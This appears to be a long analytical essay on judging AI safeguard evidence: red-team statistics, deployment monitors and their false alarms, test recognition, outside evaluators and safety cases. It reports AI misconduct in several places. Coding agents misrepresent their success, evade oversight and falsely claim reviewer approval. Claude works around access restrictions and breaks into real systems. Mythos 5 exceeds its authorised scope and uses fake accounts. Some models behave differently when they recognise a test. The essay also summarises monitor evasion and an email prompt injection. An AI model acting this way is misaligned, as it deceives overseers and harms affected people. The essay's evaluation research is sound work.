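Suppose the red team breaks the weakened version in three campaigns out of ten, then fails to break the real system. The likelihood ratio for that failure is 0.7 at best, which assumes that a safe system could never be broken. The failure therefore lowers a 50% probability that the system is unsafe to no less than 41%. The team would need nine independent failures to bring the chance that an unsafe system survives every campaign below 5%. A team that had broken the weakened version nine times out of ten would need only two.

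Ten campaigns give only a rough estimate, since three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 65%. Most developers could not afford even ten campaigns by skilled people, but automated attackers make such controls much cheaper. Estimating p₀ is harder still because it requires a system known to be safe, and Nasr and colleagues' results suggest that one would be difficult to find.

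The control can also mislead. If the developer removes a safeguard whose absence the red team knows how to exploit, the team will look more capable than it would against an unfamiliar weakness. If the target model recognises a test and behaves more cautiously than the reference did, the failed campaign is weaker evidence of security than the calculation suggests.

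## What can records from deployment show?

Red teams decide what to attack and when to stop, whereas deployment telemetry (the records of real use) includes attacks by people with their own motives and limits on time and money. It also reflects the system as it actually runs, including any safeguard that someone has switched off by mistake. But nobody designed these records as a measurement, and each kind contains only what a person or program happened to detect.

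### Five kinds of record

Automated flags are the most plentiful records from deployment. They come from a monitor, which is a judge or a simpler classifier that runs on live traffic and marks conversations that look harmful. The number of flags includes false alarms and leaves out harmful conversations that the monitor failed to flag or never received. It can also include both failed and successful attacks, since a request for malware may be flagged even if the target model refused. The self-assessment monitor that Zhang and colleagues describe avoids mixing the two by recording whether Claude refused.

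Abuse investigations try to establish who was behind a suspicious account, what they wanted and how far they got. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations by suspected state-sponsored groups, spyware vendors, fraudsters and others that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The investigators tried to estimate how much AI had added to an operation's speed, scale and depth, which a judge can't do from a single response. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases and says they are not typical, so they can't be used to estimate the rate of misuse. Only one case involved its Fable or Mythos-class models. Those models may be harder to misuse, but attackers may also have had less access to them, or less time to use them.

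User reports depend on someone noticing a problem and reporting it. Anthropic has an email address for reports of jailbreaks and other safety problems, but people who jailbreak a model for profit have no reason to use it. Victims may not know that anything happened. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) mentions a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, through which a specially written email could expose private data without the user doing anything.

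Bug bounties pay outsiders to report weaknesses. Anthropic's programmes cover its classifiers as well as ordinary security flaws. A bounty produces a list of distinct weaknesses, and the length of that list depends on the prizes, the rules, the number of people looking and what the company accepts. Anthropic closed Rehberger's report on auto mode as "Informative", so a count of accepted vulnerabilities might leave out an attack that worked.

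An incident review starts from a known failure, and it can miss others if it doesn't search all the relevant records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines tests in which Claude broke into real systems because a misconfiguration had connected the tests to the internet. The company first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It had overlooked a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access, and these contained a fourth. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, and a first pass picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review more closely. Claude found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. The wider search is much stronger evidence that there was no fifth incident, although Claude may have missed the same things when reviewing the transcripts as it did during the tests.

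### Real users and real tools

Laboratory tests replace users, tools and incentives with stand-ins. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study for the research organisation Transluce, examined 8,600 real sessions with programming agents. Without an attacker provoking them, agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of the sessions and evaded oversight in about 2%. Some added code to the main version of a project without permission, or falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work. The sessions came from one public collection and Transluce's own traffic, so the rates may differ elsewhere.

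Real websites can also expose behaviour that a simulation leaves out. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. A simulated website would contain such a form only if a tester had thought to add one. The paper also describes Claude working around a restriction to reach data behind a fee or an access token. Some of the cases involved US government agencies' websites, though Anthropic says the harm was minimal.

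### Models that recognise a test

Real use also gives a model less reason to think it is being tested. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues measured this at OpenAI with GPT-5.2 in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They asked a fresh copy of the model whether each transcript came from a test or from ordinary use. They also searched the model's written reasoning for remarks about being in an alignment test and for reasoning about how it was being overseen. The table shows some results.

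| Source of the transcripts | Classified as a test when asked | Mentions an alignment test in its reasoning | Reasons about oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Tests for scheming against overseers | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench, a programming test | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |

The first column shows how well the model could distinguish tests from real conversations when asked, not whether it was doing so during the tests. The model seems to have relied mostly on obvious signs such as exam-style questions. The 5.38% of real conversations it mistook for tests came largely from people trying out the model or asking for help with school assignments.

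Other models also distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined the internal activity of six models and reports that a simple classifier could separate the two kinds of prompt in all six. The classifier scored above 0.7 on a ranking measure where 0.5 is chance.

Recognising a test does not always change what a model does. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study in which only five of 25 models complied with requests at rates that differed by more than one percentage point depending on whether they thought they were being observed. It also cites work in which models' remarks about being tested had little effect on their behaviour. However, OpenAI says that awareness of a test has already influenced the results of some alignment evaluations. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language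 Models* (2026), one outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

Test recognition can also bias the attack success rate (ASR) in either direction. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that a model may behave well because it expects someone to check, or badly because it believes its actions have no consequences. The first makes the ASR too low and the second makes it too high. An assessor therefore can't correct for test recognition just by adding a few points to the measured rate.

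### Tests built from real conversations

OpenAI has tried to make testing before release more like deployment, using a method called deployment simulation. The company takes a random sample of recent conversations and cuts each one off after a user's message. The new model writes the next response, and a judge labels it. The share labelled as misbehaviour is a forecast of the rate after release, and the company can check that forecast by running the same judge on real traffic.

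GPT-5.2 classified 5.12% of the simulated conversations as tests, almost the same share as for real ones. The forecasts from simulation were also fairly informative. Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and fixed their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the results. Where the rate of some disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with seven for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts.

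The forecasts of exact rates were less impressive. On average, they were no better than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The worst error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the measured rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the large errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, which engineers may be able to fix.

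A good forecast also does not show that the judge is right. The same judge labels the simulated and the real responses, so if it misses a kind of harm, the forecast and the measured rate can match exactly and both be too low.

The choice of conversations matters more for security. The main experiments left out business accounts, the API, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. A careful attacker could easily fall into one of those groups. The conversations were also with an older model, so they contain attacks that people had adapted to that model's defences rather than the new model's. A sample of a million conversations has only about a 10% chance of including a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations.

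Outside researchers usually have no access to such conversations, so Williams and colleagues also tried WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on it were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private data. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Bridging private deployment evidence and public AI evaluation*, present evidence from real conversations as a complement to stress tests. This seems right, because severe attacks rarely appear in a random sample.

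### Why most flags are false

Even a good monitor raises mostly false alarms when harm is rare. Take a million conversations, 500 of them harmful, and a monitor with 90% sensitivity and a 1% false-positive rate:

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 450 | 9,995 | 10,445 |
| Not flagged | 50 | 989,505 | 989,555 |
| Total | 500 | 999,500 | 1,000,000 |

Only 450 of the 10,445 flags (4.3%) are correct. Reading them all at two minutes each would take about 350 hours. Raising the sensitivity to 100% would increase the share of correct flags to only 4.8%. To make half of them correct, the developer would have to cut the false-positive rate from 1% to about 0.045%.

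The number of flags is also a very poor guide to the amount of harm. A monitor with a false-positive rate of 1.045% would raise about the same number of flags even if none of the million conversations were harmful. Correcting the total with human labels works only if the false-positive rate is known far more precisely than the difference between 1.045% and the original monitor's rate.

Investigators can learn more from weak flags by grouping them by account. If a harmless user has 20 conversations in a day, and each has an independent 1% chance of a false flag, the chance of three or more flags is about 0.1%. An abuser with ten harmful conversations would almost certainly reach three. But the flags on one account are often not independent. A security researcher who studies malware all day may trigger the same false alarm in every conversation.

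### MagicSchool's false alarms

MagicSchool's judges produced so many false alarms that they used up its analysts' time. The company had a second model re-examine 140,000 failures from 2.5 million evaluations over six months, and it did not confirm 94% of them. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company then raised the share of correct flags from 0.6% to 49% by adjusting 21 evaluators, each a judge instructed to look for one kind of failure.

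Those two percentages come from 2,482 invented test cases, not from live messages. Before the changes, the evaluators raised 4,002 flags on these cases, of which 24 were correct. Afterwards they raised 88, of which 43 were correct, so they found more real failures and raised fewer false alarms. The improvement may be smaller on new cases, because the company adjusted the evaluators using these same ones. It also checked the earlier flags partly with fixed rules and the later ones entirely by hand.

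To check whether the evaluators had become too lenient, the company tested them on 570 invented severe failures, and the evaluators detected all of them. But some evaluators were tested on only 12 cases. An evaluator that detects all 12 could still have a true detection rate as low as 73.5%, even for failures of exactly that kind.

A larger set of this kind would still not show what the evaluators miss in live use. The existing set's makers deliberately dropped borderline cases, but real failures can be subtle or of a kind nobody imagined. Some of the models that wrote the cases also serve as judges, and they may easily detect the kinds of failure they write. The AI Security Institute's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026) calls the general problem, showing that invented attacks represent real ones, difficult and unsolved.

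One of MagicSchool's changes could reduce detection of subtle failures much more than blatant ones. Many of its evaluators now run the judge up to five times and raise a flag only if every run agrees. If five runs are independent and each has a 99% chance of catching a blatant failure, all five will catch it 95% of the time. For a subtler failure that each run catches 80% of the time, the figure falls to 33%. Repeated runs of one judge tend to agree, so the real loss is probably smaller, but a test made up of blatant failures would hardly reveal it. MagicSchool keeps split verdicts in a separate list and says the rule would not suit a system that blocks harmful messages in real time.

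Reviewers can measure missed harm directly by reading a random sample of unflagged conversations. In the example with a million conversations, 50 of the 989,555 unflagged ones are harmful, or about one in 20,000. Reviewers would have to read about 59,000 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

### Claude's assessments of its own conversations

Anthropic's self-assessment monitor, which Zhang and colleagues described in October 2026, prompts Claude to state what kind of harm a conversation involves and how urgently a person should look at it. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the monitor on Claude Fable 5 caught 78% of all the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged and 94% of those the classifier had marked as high-priority.

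The monitor has also revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified. 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), a Chinese account of the study, describes a single business customer with more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse. Such discoveries are good evidence that the monitor adds to Anthropic's other tools, but they don't show how much harm all the tools together still miss.

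The 78% doesn't show that either, because it comes from a comparison with another model. Suppose 500 conversations are harmful and the stronger classifier flags only 300 of them. Self-assessment might flag 234 of those (78%) but only 20 of the other 200, because those conversations mislead both models. Self-assessment's true sensitivity would then be 51%. The comparison would also count the 20 correct flags as false positives.

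One reason to expect such shared errors is that, according to 凤凰网, Anthropic trained Claude for this task on assessments by a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, and rewarded it for giving similar priority scores. Claude may therefore have learned that model's systematic errors along with its skill. But when the researchers removed all examples of cyberattacks or financial fraud from the training data, Claude still recognised nearly as many of those cases, so it had learned something more general than a list of forbidden topics. The stronger model could still be wrong about what counts as harmful.

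The monitor runs in the background and does not block responses. When the researchers used it to block attacks, the attackers' success rate fell only from 79% to 54%, because blocked attackers could reword their requests and try again. A background monitor gives attackers less to learn from. But the 78% may overstate how well it would detect people who know about it and write their requests to avoid it.

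### Why a quiet record can mislead

When a monitor raises no flags, there may have been no misuse, or the monitor may have been switched off. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a case of the second kind. Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search the affected conversations for harmful biological content, and it marked 1,197 as high risk. All but 62 came from the company's own teams or from deliberate red teaming. Staff read those 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts and found no clearly concerning misuse. That is fairly reassuring, but nobody reports reading a sample of the conversations Sonnet 5 didn't mark as high risk. A developer can find out sooner that a monitor is off by regularly sending known harmful requests through the live system and checking that they raise a flag.

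Attackers can also hide by spreading a task over many requests or accounts, so that no single conversation looks alarming, or by doing the most suspicious part with a model on their own computers. Privacy rules can make such patterns harder to find. Anthropic has agreed not to keep some business customers' conversations, so its investigators can't go back and search them. In November 2026 the company released a test version of a tool for these customers. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* that the tool looks for misuse spread across many requests while the data stays in the customer's own cloud storage.

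The number of flags may change for reasons unrelated to security. New features attract new users, and a more capable model may attract more serious attackers. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more during one model's deployment than between successive models, although changes to the model's instructions may explain part of this. Changes to the monitor can also affect the number of flags. At MagicSchool, an upgrade to one judge cut the share of responses that passed its accuracy check from 97% to 11% in a day, with no real change in the responses.

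The number of recorded incidents depends on how many attacks people attempt, how many succeed and how many of those the company notices. Two companies can therefore record the same number of incidents even if their systems differ in both the share of attacks they resist and the number that succeed. One company might record ten incidents because attackers tried 2,000 times and succeeded 200 times, and it noticed 5% of the successes. Another might record ten because attackers tried 50 times and succeeded 20 times, and it noticed half of the successes. The first system resisted 90% of attacks and the second only 60%, but the first suffered ten times as many successful attacks.

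The strength of the evidence from a month without recorded incidents therefore depends mostly on how likely the company is to notice a successful attack. Suppose an insecure system suffers 20 successful attacks a month and a secure one suffers one. If the company has a 5% chance of noticing each success, the insecure system has a 36% chance of a month with no recorded incidents and the secure one has a 95% chance. The likelihood ratio is 0.38, which lowers a 50% probability that the system is insecure to 27%. If the company notices half of all successes, the insecure system would have a month with no recorded incidents only about once in a million. To estimate the chance of noticing a successful attack, a developer can have a red team attack the live system without warning the people who monitor it, then calculate what share of the successful attacks appear in the records.

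## Does it matter who carries out the assessment?

A developer holds its own deployment records, so outsiders see only what it shows them. It usually also chooses the tests, pays for them and decides which results to publish. Bringing in an outside assessor fixes less of this than people tend to assume, because an assessor from a separate organisation may still not use independent methods.

An assessor can be independent of the developer in method, organisation or both. Using different prompts, judges or attacks makes an assessor's errors unlikely to match the developer's, and an assessor from an independent organisation has nothing to gain from a good result. An outside body that reruns the developer's test with the same prompts and judge will repeat the developer's errors. A red team inside the company could invent new attacks and find what that test missed, but its members may own shares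 in the company, and they have to keep working with the colleagues whose release they delay.

Using a different method mainly protects against honest mistakes, while having a separate organisation run the test protects against small decisions that tilt a result, such as when to stop testing, which of two defensible judges to use or how to word a borderline finding. Rehberger's attack on Claude Code was independent in both method and organisation. He devised it himself and published the result even though Anthropic had closed his report. Trajectory Labs wrote its own scenarios and kept them from Anthropic, but it was working for Anthropic at the time.

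### Checking the work or testing the claim

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic and OpenAI, sorts outside assessments by their function. Confirmation checks the developer's own work. Robustness tests the same safety claim by another method. Each takes several forms:

| Form | What the assessor does | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Replication (confirmation) | Reruns the developer's tests | Flaws in the design of the tests |
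| Methodology review (confirmation) | Examines whether the tests measure the right thing | Faults that appear only when the tests run |
| Holistic review (confirmation) | Follows the argument from the results to the conclusion | Differences between the documents and the working system |
| Open-ended assessment (robustness) | Applies tests of its own choosing | Whatever its own methods cover badly |
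| Adversarial testing (robustness) | Tries to break the safeguards | Attacks that the testers don't think of |

According to the Forum, replicating a test can expose coding errors, unexpected sensitivity to small changes in a prompt and biased scoring. But replication requires a nearly identical version of the model and full documentation of the original test, and the Forum concedes that assessors often have trouble getting these.

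The Forum treats robustness as a matter of method. It allows a company's own staff to carry out an open-ended assessment if they are sufficiently separate from the team that ran the original tests. That is a reasonable way to guard against errors, but the company still has an interest in the result.

The third function is supplementation, in which outside specialists help the developer design or run its tests. A biologist, for example, might point out risks that AI researchers would overlook. This help can make the tests much better, but it is not a check, and calling it an external evaluation would be an overstatement because nobody outside the company has examined the conclusion.

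### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's publicly released models. A direct competitor is among the assessors least likely to share the developer's interest. Both companies relaxed some of the safeguards outside the models to allow the testing, so the results describe the models rather than the products people use.

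OpenAI (2025) found that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 generally resisted jailbreaks less well than its own o3 and o4-mini. In one scenario, however, the Claude models performed about as well as o3 once OpenAI accounted for its automatic grader's errors. Some of the apparent gap between the two companies' models therefore came from differences in grading accuracy. This may be because a grader used mostly on one company's models is less accurate on responses in another company's style.

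The correction removed a lead for OpenAI's own model, which makes it easier to believe than a correction in that model's favor would be. It also required people who were willing to examine the results behind the score. If the companies had published only the grader's figures, the error would have remained despite the competitor's independence.

Another test probably favoured Claude. It measured whether a model keeps to its standing instructions when a user tries to talk it out of them. OpenAI's red team had produced the conversations by attacking particular models, and OpenAI then replayed the same messages to Claude, which did slightly better than o3. OpenAI says it expected this result because the attacks targeted its own models. A fair comparison would have required the red team to spend as much effort attacking Claude.

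OpenAI also warned that it knew its own models far better than Anthropic's and was not attempting an exact comparison. Outside assessors often have this handicap, and may miss a weakness that someone who works with the system every day would find quickly. But Anthropic tested OpenAI's models in areas that OpenAI had not prioritized, such as whistleblowing.

### What METR could see at Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has reviewed Anthropic's work several times, on very different terms. The reviews cover misaligned models and the automation of AI research rather than jailbreaks, but anyone assessing safeguards from outside would face the same limits. The table compares three of METR's publications from October and November 2026.

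| Subject | What METR had | Anthropic's power over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment section of the August risk report | The internal version of the report | Could veto or redact; made no redactions |
| How far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research | Extensive non-public data | Could redact non-public information, and did |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 before release | Access to the model, a questionnaire and an interview | Could review and edit METR's draft; METR approved the final text |

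The review of the misalignment section is the most limited. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their review as "relatively lightweight" and say they relied solely on the report. They made minor changes after feedback from Anthropic but did not alter their conclusions.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) claims that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and very unlikely to have severe, pervasive, undetected misalignment. It also lists ways it could be wrong, including that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. Reviewers with only the report can judge whether the evidence it describes supports those claims and whether the admitted weaknesses are more serious than Anthropic allows, but they can't tell whether the tests ran as described, a judge mislabelled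 the transcripts or the company left something out.

The fourth incident in which Claude broke into real systems shows that a developer can leave out evidence by accident. Anthropic missed the relevant transcripts in its first search and found them in August while assembling material for METR. Someone reading a report based on the first search could not have known they existed. Preparing for an outside review exposed the gap before the review began, a benefit that reviewing a finished report doesn't provide.

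METR's two reviews of Anthropic's arguments about automated research show how much a conclusion can depend on what evidence the reviewer can see. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the claim that catastrophic risk from automated research was very low for Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models. METR would probably have disagreed based on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone, but later evidence from outside the report changed its verdict. Even then, METR had more than the public text. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions.

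METR had a private version of the August report and much more internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. So a conclusion can hold up even when the argument for it is too weak, and a reviewer can accept a company's overall view of a risk while doubting that the company has respected its own warning signs.

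### The October arrangement

The deeper access follows from a promise Anthropic made in September. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access, and named SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators. Anthropic requires evaluators to have expertise, including an understanding of how evaluations go wrong, and to be independent, which rules out holding equity in the company or depending on it financially or operationally.

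Anthropic has given six METR employees company equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto the publication of their conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

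For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. An assessor who has access to several companies can compare their practices, which no company's own staff can easily do.

### Money, access and personal ties

Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reported for NPR in September that Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding their work with outside evaluators while questions persisted about the science and the field's independence. Some of those questions are about money, as Anthropic pays Accenture to place evaluators inside the company. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that Anthropic itself said pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture is very large and hardly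 depends on one client, but it still has a reason to want the contract renewed.

An evaluator that refuses fees can still depend on AI companies in other ways. METR (2026) states that it assessed Claude Mythos 5.2 under an unpaid agreement, and METR's *Updates* report funding commitments of around $71 million over six months. But AI companies give METR access to models and free use of them, and it needs both for its research.

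Transluce, which studied misbehaviour by programming agents, discloses its financial ties in more detail than most evaluators. Its *Independence and Transparency Policy* states that 32% of its 2025 revenue came from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, as unconditional donations. It holds no equity in AI developers, refuses money that would give a funder editorial control, and had carried out no paid evaluations by November 2026. It also bars anyone with a significant financial interest in a developer, including one held through a spouse or dependant, from evaluating that developer's systems.

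Such rules leave gaps. The policy counts a donor as a developer's employee only if the person worked there when making the gift, so the 38% would not include a donation from someone who left the month before with a large shareholding. A sibling's shares would not automatically disqualify an evaluator either, though staff must report potential conflicts and Transluce may then act on them.

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, objects to AEF-1, the standard behind the policy. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluators, wrote AEF-1 for its own field. Bak-Coleman argues that its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that it doesn't require donors to disclose their stakes in AI companies. Better drafting could close those gaps, but his remaining objection is harder to meet. He argues that no disclosure rule can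 stop an evaluator from worrying that a harsh report will be its last, because the developer controls access to the next model.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, makes a similar case against METR in particular. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those people. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR. He also rejects the comparison that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, draws between embedded evaluators and the supervisors whom regulators place in banks, because Anthropic could end METR's access whenever it liked, while a bank can't remove its supervisors.

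Gyges is right about authority, and the October terms do not change that. The objection to METR's ties is harder to act on. The Frontier Model Forum notes that few people can both test models thoroughly and understand a field such as biosecurity, and many of them are likely to have worked for the companies or to know people who do. Replacing them with people who have no ties to the industry could produce an assessment that is free of influence but misses most of the problems.

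METR's record is somewhat reassuring because it suggests that an assessor can criticise a developer without ending their relationship. In March 2026 METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring and had found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic widened METR's access that autumn. We can't tell from this whether METR has ever softened a report.

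### Secrecy and selective publication

Anthropic says it does not publish everything because some of the information would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. The security argument is strong for a list of working jailbreaks. It also applies to giving evaluators access, since each additional organisation with access gives attackers another target. METR reported two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

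Commercial redactions kept more from readers in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for them. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential details that might help its competitors move faster. METR had secured the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, so readers at least know how much they are taking on trust. That is a good deal, because METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

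Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, thinks private checking is premature. An auditor can work in private when there is a settled standard to audit against. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that no such standard exists for the risk of losing control of AI, so other researchers need to see the evidence to develop one. The argument is weaker for a jailbreak test, because an assessor can publish a judge's error rates without publishing the jailbreaks. Outsiders would still need to see the definition of a successful attack.

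The effect of selective publication can be calculated. Suppose 80% of secure systems and 20% of insecure ones pass an assessment, and a system is equally likely to be secure or insecure before testing. The public then learns that a system passed.

| What happened before the public learned of the pass | Probability that the system is insecure |
|---|---|
| One assessor, who would have published any result | 20% |
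| One assessor, but the developer would have vetoed a failure | 20% |
| Three independent assessments, of which the developer published a pass | 33% |
| One assessor, who turns a quarter of failures into passes to protect future access | 32% |

A published pass is equally strong evidence whether or not the developer could have vetoed its publication, provided the veto doesn't influence the assessor. But a veto lets developers hide failures, and the public can't infer anything from silence unless it knew an assessment was under way. A pass is weaker evidence if the developer commissioned several assessments and published a favourable one, since an insecure system has a 49% chance of passing at least one of three. Readers could tell these cases apart if developers announced each assessment before it began.

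In the last row, pressure on the assessor makes a pass much less informative, but a failure still has a likelihood ratio of 4, the same as without pressure, because the pressure removes the same share of failures from secure and insecure systems. METR's doubts about the early-warning threshold therefore deserve full weight even from someone who accepts everything Gyges says about METR's ties to Anthropic, while its agreement that the risk was low deserves somewhat less.

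Two organisations can also publish separately on the same events. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Claude Mythos 5 went beyond what the testers had authorised in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) appeared alongside AISI's report in October. Neither organisation was disinterested, since Anthropic had made the model and AISI had deliberately left internet access on. Both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagreed about why newer models had behaved better, which could be due to better training or greater awareness of being tested. Someone who read only one report might not have known that the explanation was in dispute.

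## How is mixed evidence combined, and what if it disagrees?

An assessor may have an attack success rate (ASR) from a judge, a few hundred human labels, a red team's report and a month of deployment records. These are hard to combine, mostly because "the system is secure" is too vague for any of them to support or refute. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) found that red-teaming exercises differed in their threat models, what they tested, the setting and the decisions that followed. Two exercises can therefore reach opposite results without contradicting each other. The assessor should write down the specific claim being tested before collecting evidence.

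### Splitting the claim

Suppose a company is about to release a chatbot and is mainly worried about malware. Each claim below covers part of what "secure" might mean, and includes a threshold and either an attacker or a condition.

| Claim | Automated grading | Human review | Adversarial testing | Deployment telemetry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual users with published jailbreaks get usable malware from under 1% of requests | Supports or refutes, after correction | Provides the correction | Says little, since it uses other attacks | Can refute |
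| A skilled attacker with a week to spend can't find a method that works on most malware requests | Can refute, if a prepared attack works | Confirms which attacks worked | Supports or refutes | Can refute |
| At most one in 20 of the answers that get through would save an expert any work | Weak either way | Supports or refutes, if specialists do it | Supplies answers to read | Can refute, if investigators find one in use |
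| The company notices at least half of successful attacks within a day | No bearing | Confirms which attacks succeeded | Supports or refutes, if the attacks are unannounced | Provides the records to check |
| Every safeguard in the tests is running for every customer | No bearing, unless the test uses the live product | No bearing | Can refute, on the live product | Supports or refutes, using known harmful requests |

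Many cells are marked only "can refute". For example, one investigated case of a criminal using a general jailbreak refutes the claim about skilled attackers, but a month without such a case barely supports it.

The company also has to decide whether one claim can make up for the failure of another. It might accept a failure on the second claim if the fourth holds, because fast detection may keep the damage small even when a skilled attacker breaks the chatbot. No other claim can make up for a failure on the fifth, because the other results would then apply to a product that some customers aren't using.

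### Safety cases

Industries such as aviation and nuclear power set out this kind of reasoning in a document called a safety case. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, uses the UK Ministry of Defence's definition of a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment.

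For the chatbot, the claim might be that skilled attackers will rarely get working malware. The argument linking the evidence to this claim would be that an attacker has to get past the model's refusals and then a filter, and do so repeatedly before the company closes the account. The evidence would include the red team's logs, specialists' assessments of what the team obtained, and a test of how quickly investigators noticed.

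A good safety case also lists its defeaters, which are claims that would break the argument if true. For example, the red team may be less skilled than real attackers, someone may publish a working jailbreak, or the filter may be off for some customers. The developer can answer a defeater with more evidence, narrow the safety claim to avoid it, or admit that the doubt remains. A specific defeater is more useful than a general warning that tests are imperfect, because the developer then knows what to watch for after release.

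Google DeepMind's paper describes two forms of argument for misuse. An inability case argues that the model isn't capable enough to help an attacker much. Once the model is capable enough, the developer needs a control case, which argues that the safeguards prevent misuse, and red teaming can then look for flaws in those safeguards. If a model refuses to write malware, the refusal supports a control case because it shows a safeguard working, but it is a problem for an inability case because it hides whether the model could write it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* accordingly reports that developers' policies share an intention to test models in a way that does not underestimate their full capabilities.

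Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) work through a control case for a hypothetical developer in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. A red team first estimates how much effort it takes to evade the safeguards. The developer puts that estimate into an "uplift model", which calculates how much the extra effort would discourage misuse. The procedure continues after release, so the developer has a running estimate of risk and can respond quickly to new threats.

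A simplified calculation shows why the running estimate matters. Suppose 1,000 people would like to misuse the chatbot, evading its safeguards takes 40 hours, and 2% of them would put in that much time. About 20 would succeed. If one of them publishes the method, the effort falls to an hour, and 60% would put in that hour, about 600 would succeed. The red team's original estimate could have been correct and the safety case would still have failed within a day. This approach estimates the number of successful attackers, which bears on a release decision more directly than an ASR does. Its weak point is that the share of people who would put in a given amount of effort is hard to measure, since few would-be attackers will answer a survey.

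OpenAI adopted the idea in the autumn of 2026. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those in aviation would be hard. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* extended the approach from training to release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document, says a safety review must assess both the model and its safeguards before staff can use the model outside an isolated research environment, and again before the public can use it. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the release.

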